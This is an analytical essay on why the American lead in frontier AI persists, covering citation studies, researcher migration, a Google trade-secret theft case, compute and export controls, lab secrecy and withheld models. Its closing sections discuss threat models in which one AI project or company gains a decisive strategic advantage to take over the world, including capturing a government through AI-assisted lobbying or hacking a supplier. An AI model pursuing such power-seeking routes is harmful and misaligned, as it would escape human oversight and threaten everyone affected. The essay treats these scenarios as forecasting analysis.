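Patent examiners add citations of their own and have no particular reason to favor local inventions. If American patents cited one another only because they covered more similar technology, examiners' citations should show the same national bias as inventors' citations. Singh and Marx found a strong bias in the inventors' citations and none in the examiners'. Thompson, who had cast doubt on the local effects, also found that national borders were a lasting barrier. In his earlier comparison, *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2006), inventors'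 citations were 20% more likely than examiners' to stay within the country.

None of this explains why borders slow knowledge down. Language is probably one reason, since Singh and Marx found that American knowledge reached other English-speaking countries more easily than distance alone would predict. They also acknowledge that the growth of the national effect may partly reflect changes in American specialization or in how the patent office works.

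### Knowledge that follows people

In *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, Breschi and Lissoni (2009) offer a simpler explanation for the local effects, suggesting that knowledge stays in a city because inventors who change jobs seldom move away. They studied American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry, and recorded who had worked with whom and who had changed employers. Once they accounted for these ties, being nearby made much less difference. In an earlier paper, they had found that local effects tended to vanish where no chain of colleagues connected the inventors of the two patents.

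Knowledge can travel far when people carry it. *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (Kerr, 2008) used inventors' names to estimate how many researchers in the United States came from each of several ethnic backgrounds. It found that researchers abroad cited U.S.-based researchers of their own ethnicity more often. A 10% increase in a country's scientific ties to the United States was associated with 1–3% more manufacturing output in that country. Because growing countries might send more scientists abroad, Kerr also used changes in American immigration quotas, which those countries' growth had not caused.

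Chinese science seems to have benefited in the same way. *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science* finds that Chinese researchers abroad helped China catch up between 2000 and 2015, partly by writing papers with colleagues at home. This is good evidence that emigrants share open science, but weaker evidence about whether they share a frontier lab's secrets, which an employee can't put in a joint paper.

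Knowledge in scientific papers also spreads farther than knowledge in patents. *Spreading the Word* (Belenzon and Schankerman, 2010) found that citations to university patents fell sharply over about the first 150 miles and were much rarer across state lines, while citations to scientific papers fell more gradually. If a similar difference holds in AI, location matters more now that labs no longer publish their best methods.

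### The Bay Area or the United States

Much of the American lead in AI is concentrated in the Bay Area. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026) reports that companies within an hour of San Francisco accounted for 91% of the world's private AI market value at the end of 2025. A few giants dominate that figure, and Anthropic has since become a public company. The Bay Area's share of new AI venture capital, a measure that gives less weight to past winners, was 51.5% between July 2025 and June 2026 (SaaStr, 2026). Startups are therefore considerably more spread out than frontier labs.

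The gap equation gives a rough idea of how much the city and the country might each contribute. Suppose copying speed varies with location as much as citations do in Singh and Marx's estimates before they account for distance. In case A, a lab in the leader's own city closes 35% of its gap each month and settles two months behind. Without the metropolitan advantage, the rate falls to about 20%, so a similar lab in Boston would settle 3.5 months behind. Without the national advantage either, it falls to about 11%, and a foreign lab would settle 6.3 months behind. (This leaves out the state effect, because Singh and Marx found none for California once they accounted for distance.)

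On these figures, being in a different city accounts for a month and a half of the foreign lab's lag, and being in a different country accounts for nearly three months. The total is close to the observed Chinese lag partly by luck, because the numbers in case A are illustrative and citations show how often knowledge spreads rather than how fast. The calculation also assumes the same shortfall for all three labs, which understates the foreign lab's shortfall if it has fewer chips.

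A direct test would need a well-funded American frontier lab far from San Francisco, and no clean case exists. Microsoft and Amazon are both based near Seattle and neither has led the ECI, but both had reasons to rely on the labs they invested in. Seattle also isn't very isolated. GeekWire notes that Meta, Google and Apple have large engineering centers there, so their Seattle employees can learn what colleagues in California are doing without changing employers.

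Knowledge can cross national borders within a company, as it does at Google DeepMind. Its London staff work on Gemini with colleagues in California, so a researcher in London may know more about how Google trains its models than an OpenAI engineer a few miles from Google's headquarters does. Some of that knowledge then reaches other European companies. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind's Paris office in 2023 to found Mistral with two researchers from Meta's Paris office. Yet their frontier experience wasn't enough to produce a frontier model, and two years later Mistral was behind DeepSeek.

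Private knowledge, then, seems to spread mainly within the Bay Area and its companies' offices elsewhere. Visas, export controls and criminal law apply across the whole country. A lead that looks national may result from both, with most of the learning happening in one region and the national government controlling who and what can enter or leave the country.

### Researchers who move between countries

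Many researchers at American labs grew up and first studied in China. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing before going to Stanford. If most such people stay, the United States gains their skill and China learns little about what they do at work. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. In 2025 Matt Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions.

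Pay is one reason for researchers at American labs not to move to Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

However, fewer Chinese researchers are leaving China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports on a September 2026 Carnegie study of where top AI researchers work. China had 27.1% of them in 2022 and 40.6% three years later, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The two countries' combined share rose only from 73.5% to 74.8%, so the American loss nearly matched China's gain. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes competition over AI models as essentially a proxy for competition over talent.

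The lag figures don't fit that description very well. China passed the United States in its number of top researchers, yet its best models were some months behind in 2026. Talent may take a few years to improve a country's models. The country where a researcher works is also a poor guide to whether they have ever worked at a frontier lab, and public records may miss many who have, because those labs publish less than they used to.

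Some people with exactly that experience do go to China. Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, left for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. Neither company has led the Chinese labs on the ECI since, although both are rich. DeepSeek got close to the frontier with mostly homegrown staff. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation.

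American visa rules mostly limit who can come, rather than who can leave. Companies hire most foreign engineers on H-1B visas, which are capped each year and allocated by lottery. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, for new H-1B workers coming from abroad. A lab that pays a new researcher $350,000 can afford the fee more easily than a startup. Most foreign students who switch to a work visa inside the country are exempt. Since early 2026 the lottery has also favored higher-paid jobs. Spending more helps employers less with other rules. A 2020 proclamation keeps out Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and people born in China often wait years for permanent residence.

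Such restrictions could shorten the American lead even if they keep a few spies out, because a talented graduate who can't get a visa may join Moonshot instead of OpenAI.

China has tried to limit foreign travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped the founders of Manus, an AI-agent startup that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. Travel limits protect China's secrets and make it harder for American labs to recruit its researchers. But researchers who stay home also miss informal conversations in San Francisco, and a country that is behind has more to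 learn from those conversations than the leader does.

### Do Chinese labs learn from one another?

If knowledge spreads fast within countries, Chinese labs should also stay close to one another, and the best of them have. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each held the lead among Chinese labs at some point within about a year of R1's release, much as the lead changes hands among American labs.

Chinese AI labs use one another's methods. Moonshot built K2 with DeepSeek's technique for saving memory on long texts, and Z.ai trained its GLM-4.5 model with Muon, which Moonshot had shown to work on large models. The labs also have personal ties. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua under Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai. People also move between companies, as Luo Fuli did when she left DeepSeek for Xiaomi, a phone and car maker that trains its own models.

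Chinese labs probably depend less on private channels than American labs do. Chinese employers can enforce non-competes, and the main labs are spread across Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Much of the sharing happens through papers and open-weight models, which OpenAI and Anthropic can study too. So knowledge may spread quickly among Chinese labs without giving China much of a national advantage. That would change if Chinese labs stopped publishing but kept sharing knowledge with each other.

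### Theft

Espionage can carry knowledge across a border, which hiring and conversation rarely do. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centers. Over about a year from May 2022, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential files. He copied them into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card.

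While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded an AI company in China. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in California to make it look as if he were at work there. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

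The case shows that one employee could take a large amount of valuable material from a frontier company for months. It's less clear how much the material would have helped a Chinese lab. Chip designs are of limited use to someone who can't get an advanced factory to make the chips, and software for Google's machines needs people who understand those machines. Ding's company did not become a serious competitor, but the FBI searched his home before he could do much with the files. Convictions are also a poor measure of total losses, because they leave out thefts that were never detected.

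Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argued in 2023 that espionage, migration and open-source work would soon make any American advantage in algorithms fleeting. It quoted Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic could not stop a state that made stealing its model a top priority. Three years later, the American lead remains. Either theft hasn't happened on the scale they expected, or stolen knowledge helps a country with fewer chips less than they expected.

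The history of the atomic bomb partly supports the second possibility. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, which no stolen document could replace. By contrast, a thief who gets a complete copy of a model file can run it immediately on suitable chips, but won't learn from it how to train the next model.

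### Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution at home

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial knowledge inside the country. A 1719 law made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and workers who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as subjects. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery and the tools and plans for making it. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last general ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

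The most famous leak came through Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. Slater sailed to America in 1789, hiding his occupation. He carried the designs in his memory, where customs officers couldn't search for them. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought spinning machines based on the English ones but couldn't get them to work well. Slater rebuilt the equipment, and by the end of 1790 it was spinning cotton with water power. Ten years later William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium.

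These laws failed over several decades, as people usually point out, but the Americans did not get a good working version of Arkwright's machine until 21 years after he patented it in 1769. The laws may not have caused much of that delay, because the young United States also lacked mechanics, money and large markets. Even so, a barrier that fails completely in the long run can preserve a lead for a while, and an American lead in AI requires a delay of only several months.

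Kokotajlo thinks the British failure is weak evidence about AI, because far more knowledge leaks from a whole economy than from one AI project. Thousands of British mechanics knew how to build the machines, which mill owners had to run in buildings that visitors could enter. A single lab can keep a method to a few teams and sell only its AI's answers. In Kokotajlo's simple model, a project can build on everything the world publishes plus whatever it has kept to itself. It can pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, as long as it keeps its own discoveries secret.

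The American frontier is somewhere between those cases. Several labs employ thousands of people, many of whom know people at the other labs. Suppose an important method has a 1% chance each month of leaking abroad from any lab that knows it. The chance of a leak within a year is about 11% if one lab knows the method and about 52% if six do. Fast sharing at home helps the American labs keep up with each other, but it also gives Chinese labs more places to learn from.

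## Computing power, secrecy and unreleased models

A method that leaks to Hangzhou is useful there only if someone has the chips to test it and train a model with it. The main rival explanation for the American lead is based on this need for chips. Several American companies can each buy or rent chips and raise money on a scale that no Chinese lab can match, so they could stay close to one another and ahead of China even if they learned very little from each other, as in case B of the gap equation.

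### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, Dec 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
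| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that all of China had about two million H100-equivalents at that point, so OpenAI alone had nearly as much computing power as every Chinese company combined. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a figure of 2.8 million, but also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent in the cloud.

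Many companies share China's total compute, so the gap between individual American and Chinese labs is wider than the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. By contrast, OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American labs.

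Spending is just as lopsided, though the size of the gap depends on what is counted. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts 2026 capital spending at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In the podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, Patterson and Mallaby compared $700–800 billion a year of private AI spending in the United States with just over $150 billion in China, plus about $60 billion from the Chinese government. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. That 23-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their own profits.

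Independent Chinese labs have less money to spend on computing power. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

American export controls help keep the gap wide. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the department required a license for the H20 too. It relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its older Hopper generation in one quarter of 2026, but had stopped shipping them by November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments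 despite US approval*). Chinese developers can also use chips in other countries over the internet. To prevent this, the department announced on November 16 that exporters would need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

China can't yet replace these chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

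Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), slightly more than SpaceXAI was using. Buyers on the gray market may pay one and a half to two times the normal price for a chip, and nobody else can use it while they are using it. A leaked training method, by contrast, costs the follower little, and any number of labs can use it at once.

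### Whether copying can offset a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay argued that copying probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A method that doubles every lab's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. To catch up, labs with less compute have to gain more from new methods than the leader does.

Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to make up for it through research. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute in bigger training runs. Shortages may push labs with less compute to take more risks, but OpenAI and Google still produced most of the biggest advances. Copying also helps the labs with more compute, and even distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap only several-fold.

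The essay supports its view of copying with an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in their research spending would multiply the firm's value by about 1.6 to 2, which looks small next to a tenfold gap in compute.

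This estimate is weak evidence, and Epoch AI says it isn't directly comparable to compute. It measures market value, not capability, and leaves out how much a firm gains from its own research. If doing 10% more research itself also raised a firm's value by only 2–3%, other firms' research would be worth as much to it as its own, and copying would look very powerful.

The observed lag may be a better guide. At the illustrative rate used earlier, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 12 months behind. The average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to only a 3.8-fold gap in effective compute. If Chinese labs have a tenth of the leader's compute, they must have made up a factor of about 2.6 in some other way. Distillation alone could have done that, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they have a hundredth, the top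 of Lin's range, they must have made up a factor of 26, which is much harder to explain.

This calculation is a problem for the national view. It assumes that Chinese labs know everything American labs know, yet a tenfold shortage of compute still produces a longer lag than Epoch AI measured. Even if effective compute grew faster, at thirtyfold a year, the same shortage would produce an eight-month lag. Knowledge may well reach China more slowly, but a shortage of compute alone could explain the measured lag.

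Based on the labs' compute at the end of 2025, the same conversion puts Anthropic two months behind OpenAI and SpaceXAI five months behind. Those are roughly the actual lags among American labs, although Anthropic has since led OpenAI twice.

### Labs with too much or too little

A lab can evidently have plenty of chips and still not know how to use them well. Meta's AI division was using about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its best released model was still Llama 4 Maverick, which scored well below R1 from DeepSeek, a lab with far fewer chips. Epoch AI also suspects that xAI used compute inefficiently on Grok 3 and Grok 4.

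The founders of Thinking Machines and SSI knew OpenAI's methods, but their startups had much less compute than a frontier lab. DeepSeek and Moonshot got much closer to the frontier from China. If private knowledge from San Francisco were the main constraint, the two startups would probably have done better than the Chinese labs. This evidence is only suggestive, because both startups are young.

Meta's quick recovery after its hiring drive suggests that compute and know-how are each worth much more with the other.

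### Chinese models that came close

Kimi K3 is the best recent argument against the importance of compute. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote days before the model's release that Chinese labs were too short of compute to reach the frontier. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then released K3, and early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anika Somaia, who works at DeepMind, argued that export controls and the American data-center boom both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

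Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that training Moonshot's K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The usual rule of thumb multiplies a model's active parameters by its training tokens, and then by six. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters at a time, so its training took about 10²⁵ operations by the same rule.

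That is less than Epoch AI's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that scored about 12 points lower on the ECI. But American labs have also had a year and a half since then to improve their methods, so the comparison shows how fast efficiency has risen everywhere, rather than a Chinese advantage. The estimate covers only the main training run, which Cunningham thinks may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute. The rest goes to experiments, smaller trial models and later training.

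A shortage of good chips probably hurts labs most by limiting their experiments. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a training run the size of K3's, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in about five. A lab with the Nvidia chips could therefore test nearly ten full-size designs in the time a lab with the Huawei chips tests one. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

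K3 was also less of a surprise than many people thought. The AI blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The post estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a best guess of six, and that it is further behind in pre-training, the main first stage, than in the later stages. We would expect this pattern if compute were the problem, because a lab with few chips has the fewest shortcuts in pre-training.

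It is also unclear how little compute Chinese labs have, or how much of their progress is their own. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that K3's success may be partly due to American technology, through distillation and smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, K3 is weaker evidence that clever engineering can replace chips.

Close results on familiar tests can also hide a wider gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes private tests, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a private software test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.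 CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, so its efficiency gains are real, but they don't close the capability gap with the best American models.

If compute determines how far Chinese models lag American ones, the lag should grow as the compute gap widens. Epoch AI guessed in April that neither the lag nor the compute gap had changed much, but expected American data-center construction to widen the compute gap over the next few years. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The jump in American scores in November 2026 fits the prediction of a growing lag, although one jump doesn't establish a trend and a strong Chinese release could reverse it.

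### Keeping knowledge inside one company

Compute explains the American lead over China better than it explains why one American lab should stay ahead of the others, since all the American labs can buy chips. A lab that wants a lasting lead over its American rivals has to keep its methods secret from people who may soon work for them.

One way for a company to protect its research is to tell fewer employees about it. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a policy it called "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had clearance.

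OpenAI's staff turnover suggests how much this helps. If 18% of the people who know a method leave each year, and 300 people know it, someone will almost certainly leave within three months. If 20 people know it, the chance is 63%, and if only five do, it is 22%. Not every leaver joins a rival, so the risk of a leak is lower than these figures. But when teams are very small, researchers may repeat failed experiments because they can't see other teams' results.

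Labs have also tightened their security. The same report described OpenAI keeping some technology on offline computers, controlling room access with fingerprint scans, and blocking unapproved outside connections. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its measures include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models. At 10 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte model file would take more than two days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. These measures protect files much better than ideas. They may do more to preserve the national lead than any company's lead, because domestic rivals mostly learn from former employees who take no files with them.

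Some training data is hard for rivals to get, because they can't download it or learn it from people they hire. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. After one update, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them.

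A large audience should help OpenAI, which has around a billion users, but it doesn't guarantee the best model. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in March 2024 with far fewer users. A large audience may matter more in narrow areas such as coding, where users' choices show fairly clearly whether an answer was useful. Rivals can learn from other private data through the finished model. Mallaby gives the example of a lab that pays experts with doctorates in materials science to prepare training data. Once the model is released, a rival can question it and get much of the experts' knowledge without hiring them.

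### Models held back from release

A lab can prevent this by not releasing the model. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and that it wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an unreleased version of Gemini. Public rankings didn't include either model, but neither company was ahead of the other.

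In 2026, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least 105 days before Fable 5 gave most customers a model of similar strength. This may be the longest such gap on record at a leading lab. During that time, Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview, mainly to fix security flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Until Fable 5 came out, Anthropic may have had a larger lead than the rankings showed, although OpenAI could also have had better models than it had released.

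Governments can lengthen these gaps too, as the US government did with its temporary export controls on Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

Holding back a model delays distillation and keeps rivals from learning what is possible. As with withheld papers, this probably hurts Chinese labs more than American ones, because an employee who left Anthropic in March could have told a new employer roughly what Mythos Preview could do. Withholding a model protects a company's lead over domestic rivals only if few people know about the model or few of them leave.

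Keeping a model private also means giving up revenue from it. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers. If it had stopped serving customers, it could have doubled its research compute, which is worth between three and four months of progress at tenfold annual growth, but it would have lost revenue that helps pay for next year's chips. Google and Meta could afford to keep a model private for longer because their advertising businesses can fund the work. OpenAI and Anthropic would need investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

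### Slower diffusion in the wider economy

Leading firms in many other American industries have been pulling away from their domestic rivals. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to explain why, since about 1980, markets had become more concentrated, profits had risen, fewer new firms had entered, and the productivity gap between leaders and laggards had widened.

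Akcigit and Ates built a model of step-by-step innovation, related to those discussed earlier, and used it to compare four possible causes: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher entry costs and slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers. Slower diffusion explained the changes best. When followers learn less, leaders get further ahead, and both followers and would-be entrants have less reason to try to catch them. Possible reasons for the slowdown are that the largest firms hold a growing share of patents and that production depends more on data that firms keep to themselves.

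If the same thing happened in AI, one lab might pull away from the rest. So far, leads among the top American labs have shortened since GPT-4, even though the labs publish less. These labs also differ from the typical laggard in Akcigit and Ates's model, because each has billions of dollars and can hire its rivals' staff. Thinking Machines and Mistral are closer to that laggard. So the research seems a better guide to the gap between the frontier labs and everyone else than to the gaps among the frontier labs.

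Akcigit and Ates also inferred the slowdown in the spread of knowledge from their model rather than observing it directly. Followers who knew exactly what the leader was doing but couldn't afford the equipment would fall behind in much the same way. AI equipment is unusually expensive, so a widening gap between the largest labs and the rest would be poor evidence that secrets had become harder to learn.

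## What automated AI research would do to company and national leads

People carry much of the knowledge that spreads among American labs. If AI systems did most AI research, ideas would come faster, but fewer people would understand them well enough to take them to another lab. One company might then pull far ahead of everyone else. Its lead could also shrink, because a follower could use its own AI to copy the leader.

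### A model of hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project could become able to take over the world even if AI progress sped up gradually. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, assuming that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all the others in the industrial era could have conquered them, so at the faster pace a lead of four months to three years would be enough.

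In his model, every project can use public ideas as well as the ones it has hoarded, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas to use and pulls away from the second-best. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly as research sped up, because the institutions that keep secrets would still be made up of people. He also didn't expect much more pressure to sell inventions early, since DeepMind was then losing roughly $1 billion a year and its parent company kept funding it.

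Kokotajlo later found a flaw in this argument that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world.)

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has another 100 secret ideas and the runner-up has ten, and each adds 10% a year to the ideas it can use. If both keep all their new ideas secret, the leader's advantage grows from 90 ideas to 99 in the first year and keeps growing. Yet the runner-up always has as many ideas as the leader had about eleven months earlier. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three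 seconds behind.

The leader is worse off if most of its progress comes from public ideas. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research. When public research speeds up, both projects benefit. A runner-up that lacks 30 of the leader's ideas and gains ten a month needs three months to reach the leader's present position. At 100 a month, it needs nine days. To stay three months ahead at that faster rate, the leader would have to hoard 300 ideas.

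Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get far enough ahead. Published research may also drive less progress now than in his example, since frontier labs no longer publish their best methods.

The review quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whose position is close to the national view. Christiano found it plausible that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of that government, for example through AI-assisted lobbying.

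### Would copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo returned to the subject in 2025, commenting on Tom Davidson's essay about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If China's research ran at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, American engineers would still need about as long as they do today to take apart, understand and copy a new Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop once hardly any humans knew the secrets. A spy couldn't get a job in a company staffed by AIs, and the leader's AI would be better at stopping hackers.

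Davidson agreed about spies and hackers but doubted that they account for much copying. He thought rivals had probably learned more from what OpenAI sold and published about o1. If AI makes designing something from scratch 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with clues.

Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different followers. Davidson assumed they would have AI roughly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed they would have only human engineers. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil each had a comparable AI workforce, but he didn't expect them to have one, at least during the crucial months.

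A follower might instead have AI that is good but six months old. Davidson estimated that in a very fast takeoff, six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, or roughly a thousand times as many AI researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He conceded that a German company using Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up. It could do better by renting American AI, which would probably be available if two American labs were competing for customers. A single dominant lab that also made its own inventions would have good reason to refuse to rent out its AI.

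This led Davidson to ask why the winner would be a country. If one lab outgrew the world, it would leave other American firms behind too. If it didn't, it would need partners, and some of the best are foreign, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. The gains would stay in America only if the government restricted trade. Kokotajlo thought one company might well outgrow the world by itself and could get around an uncooperative ASML by buying it, hacking it or hiring its suppliers.

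Kokotajlo also tried to show that a small country could win, using a hypothetical in which Israel was six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He then withdrew the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with that many chips. So even on his view, a country with better ideas may lose its lead if it has far less compute.

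### Research at ten times the speed

The gap equation helps show how much the disagreement matters. In case A, where knowledge spreads faster at home, copying closes 35% of a domestic rival's gap each month and 10% of a foreign rival's, so the domestic rival settles two months behind and the foreign rival seven. If every lab's own research ran ten times faster, the steady lag would still be d/k, the shortfall divided by the copying rate, so it would change only if the copying rate did.

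| Copying | Domestic rival | Foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| Same monthly rate as before | 2 months behind, worth 20 months of progress at the old pace | 7 months behind, worth 70 months |
| Ten times faster | 6 days behind, worth 2 months | 3 weeks behind, worth 7 months |
| None | Gap grows by 7 old-pace months every month | Gap grows by 7 old-pace months every month |

The last row is the worst for the national view. Once copying stops, the domestic rival loses its only advantage over the foreign one. If both start from their present positions, after six months they are almost equally far behind, at 44 and 49 old-pace months, so the lead belongs to one company.

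In Case B, American labs stay close because they all have plenty of compute. The domestic rival's shortfall is only 0.2, so without copying it falls behind by two months of progress at the old pace every month. After six months it is 14 such months behind, and the foreign rival is 49 behind. Automation could turn a national lead into a company's lead if American labs are close today mainly because they learn from one another, but the national lead would survive if they are close because of their chips.

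Assuming that copying continues at the "same monthly rate" favors followers, because to close 35% of a gap that is ten times larger, a lab has to absorb ten times as much knowledge each month. If people could carry only as much knowledge each month as they do now, which seems closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind, both rivals in case A would fall behind by 6.3 old-pace months every month. That is nearly as bad for them as no copying.

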